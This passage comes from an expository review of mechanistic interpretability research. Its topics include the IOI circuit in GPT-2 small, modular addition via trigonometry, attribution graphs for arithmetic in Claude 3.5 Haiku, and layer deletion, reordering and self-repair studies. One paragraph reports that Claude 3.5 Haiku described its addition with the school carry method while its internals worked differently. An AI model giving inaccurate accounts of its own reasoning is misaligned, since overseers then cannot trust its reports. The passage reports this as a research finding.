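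Wang and colleagues tested the 26 heads against three standards. One is *faithfulness*, which measures how closely the circuit alone matches the whole model's performance. When they fixed every other head at its average output, the lead of "Mary" fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of the original. But a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. By faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would therefore rank higher, even though it leaves out more of what the model does.

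A circuit is *complete* if it and the model still agree after the experimenter removes the same heads from both. The two agreed when Wang and colleagues removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, the circuit's lead differed from the model's by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the model's whole lead. One such combination was heads 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9, which come from three classes and three layers. So some of what the explanation misses is also spread across layers. A circuit is *minimal* if every head in it is needed, and each of the 26 made a difference of at least 1% of the original lead in a suitable test.

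Ablating some heads in a chain can change what other heads do. Ablating all three name movers at once reduced the lead by only 5%, because the backup heads then contributed more. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network learned to do this because of *dropout*, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it does not come to depend on any one of them.

They also used the algorithm to predict a failure. If the model depends on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Between the trip to the store and John's gift, they inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as one saying she had a good day, so that both names occurred twice. With such insertions, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences. Inserting a sentence about "John" instead gave 0.4%, so the extra length was not the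 cause. But the model still ranked "Mary" higher in most cases, whereas an algorithm that removes every repeated name would have had no name left to output. The three-step description simplifies a network that weighs several graded signals.

Later studies qualify this account without overturning it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that activation patching gives incorrect results for some of the circuit's components. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task to study mistakes, and GPT-2 small got 79.7% of that paper's prompts right. That figure need not conflict with Wang and colleagues' 99.3%, which counts only how often the right name scored above the wrong one. The circuit explains an average preference between two names, and a model can rank them correctly but still score some other word above both.

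### Modular addition inside one layer

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a single-layer transformer that performs *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 8 = 5). In their account, the network treats numbers as angles and adds them with trigonometry, and the embedding, attention heads, MLP and output matrix each carry out part of the calculation. Zhao's monograph on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), discusses this network in a chapter on grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training examples.

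The mathematics shows why the work divides in this way. Suppose the modulus is $m$, and let $w = 2\pi k/m$ for some whole number $k$, called the frequency. Each number $a$ corresponds to the angle $wa$, and two identities give the angle of a sum:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb.$$

The score for each possible answer $c$ is then

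$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc,$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

On the 12-hour clock with $k=1$, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 9 has cosine 0 and sine −1, and the number 8 has cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87. The identities give the sum a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which is the angle 150 degrees, or 5 o'clock. The answer 5 scores 1, but 4 and 6 both score 0.87, so the lead is small. A second frequency widens it. If the network adds the scores for $k=1$ and $k=5$, the right answer scores 2 and the next highest scores 1.

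Each step suits a particular part of a transformer. The embedding is a lookup table, so it can store the cosine and sine of each number. Attention can bring the information about $a$ and $b$ together at the position where the network gives its answer. The identities then require products such as $\cos wa\,\cos wb$, which adding vectors cannot produce. The network needs a nonlinear step, and both the attention weights and the MLP's activation function can provide one. For instance, since $(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2 = 4xy$, neurons that squared their input could multiply two numbers that attention had only added. The last formula needs no further multiplication of this kind, because $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ are fixed for each answer $c$ and the output matrix can store them as weights.

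This algorithm takes several steps in sequence but occupies only one layer, because a layer contains an attention step followed by an MLP, and the embedding and output matrix do not count as layers. A layer-by-layer account would have a single entry, "layer 1 adds the numbers", which restates the behaviour it was meant to explain. A layer is too large a unit to show the steps of this algorithm, whereas the induction head algorithm extends across more than one layer.

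The identities hold for any network, but showing that a particular trained network relies on them takes evidence about its weights and activations. Another network might compute the same sums in a different way.

### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and used these to draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt. To find out what a feature responds to in arithmetic, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with both numbers from 0 to 99.

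For 36 + 59, the graph contains two paths that run side by side:

- On the first path, features for adding a number near 57 lead to features for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and these lead to "the sum is near 92".
- On the second path, features for a number that ends in 9 lead to features for adding a 6 and a 9 in the last place, and these lead to "the sum ends in 5".

The two results together favour 95. On a simplified reading, the model needs the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. That is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. The rough path can be off by up to 4, because any estimate from 91 to 99 would still pick out 95. Neither path needs to carry a 1 as in school arithmetic, since the rough path already takes account of the size of the whole sum.

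When asked how it got 95, the model gave the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that it learned to add and to give explanations through different processes.

The researchers tested the path for the last digit in a less obvious setting. The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in some academic citations, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When they replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. Suppressing the feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it changed the prediction through the features for the sum. Measuring only direct effects on the final scores would therefore have underestimated the feature's importance.

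How the model uses the result of an addition also depends on later steps. For example, it completes the program fragment "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it towards outputting "9", but other features that respond to the form of the expression lead later steps to use the 9 in the multiplication.

Lindsey and colleagues describe the order of the steps in addition but do not assign them to numbered layers. Each path needs several layers because features that stand in for neurons of the same MLP cannot feed into one another. The two paths are independent until the end, so one layer could contain steps from both. A layer-by-layer description might then list "near 57" and "ends in 9" together under one layer, without showing that the first contributes to the size of the answer and the second to its last digit.

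The attribution graph cannot show how a feature changes where a head attends, because its replacement model takes the attention patterns from the original model as given. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a weakness and found an instance in another task, giving the opposite of a word in French. Part of that computation seems to work by redirecting attention. Induction heads depend on this kind of step, so the graph would show that the induction head attended to "Dursley" but not why.

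### How researchers chose the cases

Researchers did not pick these behaviours at random. Wang and colleagues chose the Mary-and-John task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* uses the same task because the answer is a single token, the sentences vary in controlled ways and the results can be compared with earlier circuit research. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of their models partly because they had made much less progress in understanding them. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published examples success cases and a biased sample.

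The four cases therefore show that trained networks can spread an algorithm over several layers or fit one inside a single layer, but not how common either arrangement is. Even if every prompt in the quarter on which Lindsey and colleagues succeeded had involved a short chain of recognisable steps, the proportion of all their prompts that involve such a chain could be anything from 25% to 100%. The other three quarters might work in the same way, or they might involve thousands of small contributions with no recognisable steps.

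The methods also influence what researchers find. Path patching traces a head back to the earlier heads that affect it, so every chain it finds crosses layers. This follows from how transformers run and is not evidence that the network needed a chain that long. The informative result is which heads depend on which. For example, path patching showed that the induction heads in the Mary-and-John circuit get their keys from previous-token heads. It found no significant effect through their queries, the route that Olsson and colleagues had reported in GPT-2.

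The evidence for larger models is also limited. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, which has twice as many layers as GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads affected the scores directly. Some of those heads did not attend to either name, and Wang and colleagues did not determine what they were doing.

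## Whether neurons, heads, circuits and models form a hierarchy

Neurons, heads, circuits and whole models seem to form a hierarchy, with each level made of the things in the level below. One can check this with Craver's definition of a component, which requires that the lower item be inside the higher one and that its activity contribute to what the higher one does.

### From neuron to model

In a transformer, neurons are not a level below heads, because neurons are in the MLP and heads are in the attention step. A neuron and a head in the same layer are separate parts of that layer. Neurons and heads also affect one another through the residual stream, as separate components do. Any level below the head must be inside it, where separate computations produce its queries, keys and values.

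A head is part of a circuit if experiments have tied it to the circuit's job. Neurons can also be parts of circuits without any head in between. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes a case from InceptionV1, an image classifier that has no attention heads. Chris Olah and colleagues sorted the neurons in its first five convolutional layers into families according to what they respond to. They then followed the connections backwards from the neurons that detect curves and found a circuit with about 50,000 parameters. In it, detectors for small striped patches feed detectors for rough lines, which feed detectors for lines and early curves, which feed the curve detectors. As a test, one of the researchers set the weights of a similar network by hand, and it responded to images much as the trained neurons did. Neurons, families and the circuit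 do nest in this case, but the researchers had to discover the families.

The Mary-and-John circuit doesn't add a level between the heads and the model when the behaviour being explained is the choice of "Mary". The circuit is inside GPT-2 small and contributes to that choice, but Wang and colleagues proposed it as the full set of parts that make the choice, and the full set isn't a further part. In the same way, a heart's valves and chambers taken together aren't a further component of its pumping. The circuit would add a level if the behaviour were larger, such as writing a story in which the model has to pick the right name at some point.

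Circuits and layers usually overlap without either containing the other. In GPT-2 small, layer 9 has four heads in the Mary-and-John circuit and eight outside it, and the circuit has 22 heads in other layers.

### Two trees in one network

Groups of heads inside a circuit can add levels, if each group has a job of its own. Leaving out the negative and backup heads, the Mary-and-John behaviour gives this tree:

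- GPT-2 small ranks "Mary" above "John"
  - It detects that "John" occurs twice
    - Heads 0.1, 0.10, 2.2, 3.0, 4.11, 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9
  - It steers attention away from "John"
    - Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10
  - It copies the remaining name
    - Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0

Going by the labels that Wang and colleagues gave these heads, a tree for continuing a repeated sequence would look different:

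- GPT-2 small continues a repeated sequence
  - It records which token came before each position
    - Heads 2.2 and 4.11
  - It finds the earlier match and copies what followed it
    - Heads 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9

Head 5.5 is in both trees, but under different parents. In the first tree it only helps to detect a repetition, while in the second its output is the answer. The second tree has no name movers.

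Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner example in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They trained ten small transformers, each with four layers of four heads, on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt set the rule. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a given token and answer with the token that followed it. Under the other, it had to look up the given token's partner in a fixed table memorised during training, ignoring the rest of the prompt. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, removing the heads in layers 1 to 3 damaged copying but spared the table lookup, and removing the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. The two rules therefore have different trees in the same network, one depending on heads and the other on MLPs.

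### One part in several mechanisms

Trees for different behaviours often share parts. In 2023, Merullo and colleagues found that the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 medium and the circuit for a task about the colours of objects had about 78% of their attention heads in common. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that this study searched for each circuit only once and counted whole heads, without checking which connections between them the two tasks used. They also describe research by Dutta and colleagues, who found that the same heads in the larger model Llama-2 7B served several parts of a reasoning task. The heads identified from pattern completion alone kept accuracy above 90% on every part.

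This kind of sharing is compatible with Craver's account. Eric from the pool team could also sing in a choir, and neither the team nor the choir would be a level above the other. But sharing does rule out a single tree for the whole model in which every head has one parent.

A shared head may also do different things in different circuits. In 2026 research summarised by Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues traced the Mary-and-John behaviour prompt by prompt and found that a name-moving head can keep its general role while the signals it carries differ with the sentence template. Counting shared heads would show perfect overlap despite this difference.

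Neurons raise the same difficulty more acutely, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Suppose a neuron fires for both cats and legal terms. Its output has the same direction in both cases, so a later unit needs input from other neurons to distinguish them. The neuron may be a component in both behaviours, but it is wrong to describe it as detecting cats, because the part that does so is a group of neurons to which it belongs.

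The mixture of inputs a neuron responds to sometimes makes sense once researchers have found it. Kästner and Crook discuss CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP identified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers traced the mistake to neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

### How to choose the parts

The missing level between neurons and heads would not be a problem for Kästner and Crook. They want to explain the structure that emerges during training, as distinct from the architecture that programmers specify beforehand. They count any unit or structure that serves a specific function as a component, including a circuit or a representation spread over many neurons. They do expect components to nest, and they draw a trained system as a hierarchy with its overall behaviour at the top, components below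 it and sub-components below those. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, takes a similar approach and counts neurons, layers, circuits and activation patterns among the possible components.

Kästner and Crook argue that decomposability comes in degrees, in reply to the objection that neural networks can't be broken into parts with separate functions. They add that researchers will only learn how far a given network decomposes by trying. This reply is fair, but it makes their nested hierarchy a prediction about trained networks. The curve circuit confirms that prediction for a small portion of one image classifier.

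Williams and colleagues reject the "One True Decomposition", their name for the idea that a network has a single natural division into parts, whatever researchers want to explain. One puzzle they mention is feature splitting, where methods that search a network's activations for features return a few broad ones or many narrow ones, depending on the experimenter's settings, and researchers have no principled way to choose between the results. Williams and colleagues think this is a problem only for people who assume that one of the results must be the true one. On their view, mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms, no level is more real than another, and a decomposition is good if it helps researchers understand, predict and control the network for the purpose at hand. Mueller observes that coarse units, such as the whole residual stream, are hard to interpret, which is a practical reason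 to prefer some decompositions to others.

Hu and colleagues want researchers to go beyond choosing a useful unit by treating the choice as a hypothesis and testing it against larger and smaller units. For example, if a neuron responds selectively to something, researchers would check whether the rest of the population carries the same information. Neuroscientists who did this in the prefrontal cortex found that they could still decode the details of the task after excluding the selective neurons.

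These positions are compatible when the competing descriptions differ in how fine-grained they are. A description by heads and a description by features can both be right, just as a biologist can describe a heart by its chambers or by its cells. Pluralism helps less when two descriptions of the same behaviour are equally fine-grained but name different parts.

### Twenty circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026, *All Circuits Lead to Rome*) looked for such cases in GPT-2 small. They treated the model as a graph whose edges carry the output of one head or MLP to another. The percentages they report imply about 32,500 edges. They searched for what they call a *sheaf*, a set of edges that can still do the task when every other edge carries zero. After finding one, they searched for another, penalizing every edge the first had used.

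On the Mary-and-John task, the first sheaf had 1,158 edges and the second had 1,289. Both ranked the right name first on every sentence, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance. The overlap is very small, but it is about double the 46 or so edges that two random selections of these sizes would share. On eight other tasks, pairs of sheaves shared between 5.1% and 11.0% of their edges, with accuracies from 91% to 100%. The researchers then ran the Mary-and-John search 20 times. The 20 sheaves averaged 929 edges and together used 7,382 different edges, of which only 11 were in all 20.

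Chen and colleagues expect such results because many small contributions add up in the residual stream. Suppose six edges contribute 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to the lead of "Mary", and a lead of 7 is enough for the model to choose her. The pairs 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4 all reach 7, and they share no edges. A real network offers far more combinations. The number of ways to pick 1,000 edges out of 32,500 has more than 1,900 digits, so it would be surprising if no two gave nearly the same result. The theorem in their appendix assumes, rather than proves, that two sets with little overlap and nearly equal contributions exist. It shows that both sets will then give the model's answer as long as the difference between their contributions is small compared with the model's lead.

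Circuits that share few edges can still have the same components. For example, if one circuit connects head A to C and B to D, and another connects A to D and B to C, they have the same four heads but no edges in common. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so two circuits with over a thousand edges each probably share many of these components. The 4.1% overlap that Chen and colleagues found is in edges, so it is not comparable with the 78% overlap in heads that Merullo and colleagues found. In Craver's terms, the sheaves may differ more in how their components are organised than in which components they have.

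### The edges that every search kept

All 20 runs had 11 of the 32,500 edges in common, even though the search was penalised for reusing edges. Random selections of the same size would almost never share even one edge across 20 runs. On their own, the 11 edges ranked the right name first more than 90% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then cut the 11 edges to three and still got 86.7%. The three edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to the value of head 10.7, then to the output. This is a strange circuit for the task, because head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the score of "Mary" in the full model. A likely explanation is that nothing reaches the head's queries or keys in the three-edge version, so its attention can't depend on the words and spreads evenly over the sentence. The test sentence contains "John" twice and "Mary" once, so the head would give "John"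 twice as much attention as "Mary" and lower its score about twice as much, which leaves "Mary" ahead.

If that is right, the three-edge circuit gets the answer by counting names, using a head that normally works against the answer. Craver and colleagues' matching requirement excludes such cases, because the head's activity in the experiment differs in kind from its activity when the whole model runs. The result is better evidence of how little is needed to rank two names than of how GPT-2 small ranks them.

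Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model can do without the three edges. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is hard to explain if the edges work only as a chain, since removing one would already break it. When they excluded all three edges from the circuit search, they found no good circuit for the whole task, but they did find good ones after splitting the sentences into two groups by the order of the names. They conclude that no single edge is indispensable.

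Splitting the sentences changes the task, though. In the group that includes the usual test sentence, the right answer is always the first name, so a circuit can succeed by picking that name without detecting that "John" occurs twice. In the other group, it can always pick the second name. Neither rule would work on the mixed set, so the circuits that Chen and colleagues found for each group may be good circuits for an easier task.

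### Different circuits, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found many circuits for one task but drew a different conclusion. The two papers share an author, Jingcheng Niu. In their copying task, each prompt consisted of five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to supply the sixth. They took the words from four bands by how common they are in the training data and added a mixed set as a control. They searched for a circuit three times in each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

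The circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, circuits for different bands shared on average 37% of their edges. But circuits from repeated searches within one band shared only 39%, so most of the variation came from the search itself. Further tests gave little sign that the bands relied on different computations:

- Edges that turned up in only one condition helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as they helped their own.
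- In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
- In those models, copying the residual stream from a run on one band into a run on another made the model give the copied run's answer at least 94% of the time. Copying within a band did no better.

The researchers call the pattern *phantom specialization*. Their two-rule experiment shows that the same procedure can detect real specialization. Circuits for copying and for the memorised table shared 21% of their edges, while circuits from repeated searches on one rule shared 79%, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests cover only circuits made of edges between whole heads and MLPs, so they could miss differences between token positions or between features inside a head.

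The result also depends on what a circuit includes. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all five conditions. The model was 22 to 85 percentage points more accurate when they kept every connection leaving a selected head or MLP than when they kept only the selected edges. A circuit that researchers describe as a list of heads can therefore look much more complete than the connections they have identified.

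The two papers disagree partly about the word "mechanism". Chen and colleagues call each subgraph a mechanism, so different subgraphs are competing mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the word for the computation that the subgraphs have in common. Their usage is closer to Craver's, because he requires the parts to make up the activity that actually takes place, and a subgraph that could perform the task alone may not be doing so. Bayat Makou and colleagues have the stronger case for copying, because they moved activations between runs and compared the outcomes. Nobody has shown the same for the Mary-and-John sheaves.

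### Whether naming the behaviour is enough

Craver's levels are always relative to a phenomenon, so different tasks have different trees and we should expect their circuits to differ. This accounts for reuse and for the two groups of Mary-and-John sentences. But Chen and colleagues found many circuits for a single task, and defining components relative to a behaviour does not help if that behaviour has 20 sets of them.

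Specifying the behaviour more strictly makes the circuits found by a search more alike. Chen and colleagues ran another search method, Edge Pruning, from several random starting points. When the method only had to get the task's answer right, the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their edges. When it had to match the full model's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary, the two least similar shared 34%. Many subgraphs can satisfy a loose description such as "ranks Mary above John". A fuller description of what the model does leaves fewer candidates, though still more than one.

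The rest of the problem comes from treating a sufficient set of edges as the full set of components. In the example with contributions from 1 to 6, no pair is the real circuit, because all six edges contribute in a normal run. Couch and Harbecke's criterion gives this result, since each edge is a necessary member of some sufficient pair. On this reading, the 20 sheaves don't compete, because they are samples from a larger population of components. That population may be very large, though. The 20 sheaves together cover 23% of the graph's edges, and while some of those edges may be unnecessary even in their own sheaf, further searches would probably add more. An explanation with thousands of components might be true, but it would lose the simplicity that made circuits attractive.

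Another possibility is that the model has several separate routes to the answer, each sufficient without the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that their results are compatible with this but don't establish it, and that researchers would have to ablate several circuits in a targeted way to find out. The results for the first two Mary-and-John sheaves already count against it in that case. When Chen and colleagues removed the first sheaf from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 93% of the second sheaf's edges were still in place. A separate second route would have kept working. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second sheaf succeeds by itself only when the rest of the network is switched off.

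## What happens when whole layers are removed, swapped or repeated

Some researchers remove, move or repeat whole layers instead of experimenting on single heads or features. This lets them test both of Craver's conditions for an aggregate, that swapping parts changes nothing and that removing a part takes away only its own contribution. A block of layers that met both conditions would be more like a heap of parts than a series of distinct stages.

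### Image networks with shortcuts

Much of this research goes back to residual networks, image classifiers in which each block adds its output to its input, as a transformer layer does. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a 110-layer residual network, with most layers grouped into 54 blocks, to sort small images into ten classes. They then deleted blocks without retraining the network. Removing a single block did not noticeably change accuracy, except when the block was one of the few that shrink the image, and then the effect was modest. In VGG, an image classifier whose layers do not add their input to their output, removing any one layer reduced accuracy to chance.

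In VGG, each layer takes input only from the layer before it. In a residual network, the signal can pass through a block or around it, so 54 blocks give $2^{54}$ possible paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them. After ten deletions, the error rate was still around 20%, compared with 90% for guessing. Swapping random pairs of blocks raised the error smoothly as the disorder increased. The researchers concluded that the network behaves like an ensemble that depends little on any one member.

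The paths interact, however, because the third block applies a nonlinear function to the sum of what arrives along four of them. Counting paths explains how a signal gets past a missing block, but it doesn't show that the blocks work independently.

### Middle layers and outer layers in transformers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. On a million tokens of text, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

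The first layer was an exception in every model, and deleting or swapping it made predictions very uncertain. Lad and colleagues think it works as an extension of the embedding, which fits the earlier result that removing GPT-2 small's first MLP reversed its preference for the right name. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had found that only the first layer was crucial when layers were deleted one at a time. Swapping the last two layers also severely damaged predictions in Pythia, but not in GPT-2.

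In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made larger changes to Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, an older model with 24. They kept the outer layers in place and altered a progressively larger block of middle layers. The table ranks the changes from least to most harmful, by typical score across several benchmarks.

| Change to the middle layers | Outcome |
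|---|---|
| Run them side by side on the same input, average the results, and repeat three times | Least harmful |
| Run them in random order | Nearly as mild |
| Run them in reverse order | Gradual decline |
| Run them side by side once | Worse than reversing |
| Skip them | Worse than any change of order |
| Replace each with a copy of the centre layer | Falls quickly to chance |

Layers that run in the wrong order still contribute something, since the model does better with them than without them. The last row shows that the middle layers aren't copies of one another, because one of them cannot replace the rest. *No Free Swap* (2026) makes the same distinction with two measures. Exchanging two layers tests whether their order matters, while replacing one with a copy of the other tests whether they do the same job. In every model tested, exchanging layers was no more disruptive than replacing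 one.

### What a swap can detect

In the earlier two-layer model without MLPs, $H_1$ and $H_2$ are what each layer adds when its attention patterns are fixed, and the layers interact only through the term $H_2H_1x$. Swapping the layers changes this term to $H_1H_2x$ and leaves the rest of the output the same. If neither layer uses the other's output, both terms are zero and the swap has no effect, as in an aggregate.

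Swapping two layers can also have no effect when the layers build on each other. Suppose each layer adds a copy of its input to that input. Starting from 1, the first layer produces 2 and the second produces 4, whichever order they run in. If both layers instead read the original 1, each would add 1 and the total would be 3. Lad and colleagues interpret the mild effects of their swaps as evidence that some operations in the network are commutative, meaning that their order doesn't matter. This is a weaker claim than saying that the layers' separate contributions add up.

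Running layers side by side is a stricter test, because no layer receives another's output. But Sun and colleagues averaged the results, so in a block of ten layers each contribution was scaled to a tenth of its normal size. This averaging would hurt even a perfect aggregate, and several passes would help it recover. That may partly explain why repeated passes helped, and why the best number of passes grew with the size of the block. Sun and colleagues suggest instead that some layers contribute only after others have supplied the right input. Adding up the contributions without averaging them would help separate the two explanations.

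Swapping neighbouring layers is a weak test partly because it reverses the order of only one of the 66 pairs of layers in a 12-layer network. If an experimenter exchanged layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 small, the induction heads in layer 5 would run before previous-token head 4.11 but still after head 2.2. Most of the Mary-and-John circuit would keep its order. Reversing the whole network would reverse all 66 pairs, and a random shuffle would reverse half of them on average.

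### Abilities that averages hide

Lad and colleagues warn that averaging over many tokens may hide effects on particular kinds of token. If swapping layers destroyed an algorithm that the model needs for 2% of its predictions, the model could still get the other 98% right, and its overall score would barely drop.

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, scores on mathematical and abstract reasoning fell most steeply under most of the changes to the layers, while common-sense questions held up better. Running the middle layers side by side caused a gradual decline on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. In one example, the altered model set up the right calculations for the cost of three sets of clothes but then multiplied 42 by 3 and got 142. The researchers summarised Llama 2's scores on five benchmarks by their median, which can stay the same even when the lowest score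 drops to zero.

In *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024), models with deleted or inserted layers scored zero on GSM8K and on a programming test, so the paper measured the damage with multiple-choice questions. Those scores alone would not show that the models could no longer solve maths problems.

Layer order matters more in some models than in others. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) studied transformers that make predictions from tables of data. Across 60 datasets, average accuracy fell from 80.6% to 65.0% when the layers ran in a shuffled order and to 68.2% when they ran in reverse. Both changes kept every learned layer, so the loss comes from order alone. Sun and colleagues found Pythia more sensitive to order than Llama 2.

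### The Hydra effect

If deleting a layer changes little, the layer may have contributed little, or other layers may have made up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separated these possibilities in a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, they measured how much each layer's output added to the score of the model's top answer. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the remaining layers again.

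In their examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution after the replacement, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLPs that normally lower the score of the top answer also lowered it less after the replacement. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer had added 10 to the score, replacing its output would lower the score by only about 3.

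Deleting a layer from Chinchilla changes what later layers do, whereas the heads in the earlier toy example were interchangeable. Chinchilla's layers therefore fail the second condition for an aggregate, even when the deletion barely affects the output.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused self-repair in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it, though it might still encourage it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks parts of a network and so favors networks that still work when this happens. Their experiments intervened on whole layers, so they don't show which heads respond or what those heads respond to.

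### How much later layers build on earlier ones

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, directly measured how much later layers depend on earlier ones. They ran maths word problems through Llama 3.1 70B, skipped one layer at a time, and recorded how much each later layer's contribution changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the contributions of later layers considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. The second-half layers mattered just as much for the prediction being made, but they had almost no effect on how the model processed later tokens.

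On this evidence, the second half of the model is fairly close to an aggregate, because each layer adjusts the current prediction and few layers depend on the others. The first half looks more like an organised process.

A second version of the experiment subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer, without letting the change spread any further. A few pairs of layers, not always adjacent ones, showed strong direct effects. Csordás and colleagues take these to be mechanisms like induction heads, which run across several layers and tokens. An algorithm can therefore link two distant layers while most of the layers between them contribute little to it.

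Neighbouring layers also interact in a way that deletion scores don't measure. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the similarity between neighbours averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before it. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other in this way. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

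This correction depends on order, since a layer can't correct a contribution that hasn't been added yet. GPT-2, in which swaps did so little damage, is one of the two families without it. However, the correction appears in the Mistral family, and Sun and colleagues found that Mistral 7B tolerated reordering about as well as Llama 2. A model can therefore have order-dependent organisation even if its benchmark scores decline only gradually when its layers are reordered.

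Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that models use more layers on harder maths problems or on questions that require more steps. They then trained linear maps to predict the internal states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway up the small model corresponded to one halfway up the large model. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. If so, the same stage takes more layers in a deeper network, and a layer's number doesn't identify its stage. But even the best-matching layers may not match perfectly, so the maps don't rule out new computation in the larger model.

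*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found that Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes underuse their depth, whatever the training method or task. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) argues that most layers in language models work like an averaging ensemble rather than combining earlier layers' results into new ones.

According to *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), a small effective depth isn't direct evidence that a model underuses its layers, because adding each layer's output to a running total makes this measure small in any deep network. Training can also change how a model uses its layers. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on a relational reasoning task did use more layers for harder cases, most clearly when the fine-tuning was less constrained. In small models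 that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths, later steps of a calculation also reached deeper layers.

### One set of weights at many depths

In most networks each layer has its own weights and runs once, so "layer 5" refers to both a set of weights and a step in the computation. In networks that run the same layers repeatedly, one set of weights is used at several steps.

Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, pointed out that a residual network whose layers all share one set of weights is the same thing as a shallow network with a loop:

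$$h_t = K(h_{t-1}) + h_{t-1}.$$

Here $h_t$ is the state after $t$ passes and $K$ is the shared operation. The researchers wanted to explain why the largest residual networks had over a thousand layers when the brain's main visual pathway has about half a dozen areas. An area that reuses its connections over time could do the work of many layers. On the ten-class image task, networks with shared weights kept most of their performance. The sharing wasn't quite complete, because they usually had to normalise the activity separately at each step to get good results.

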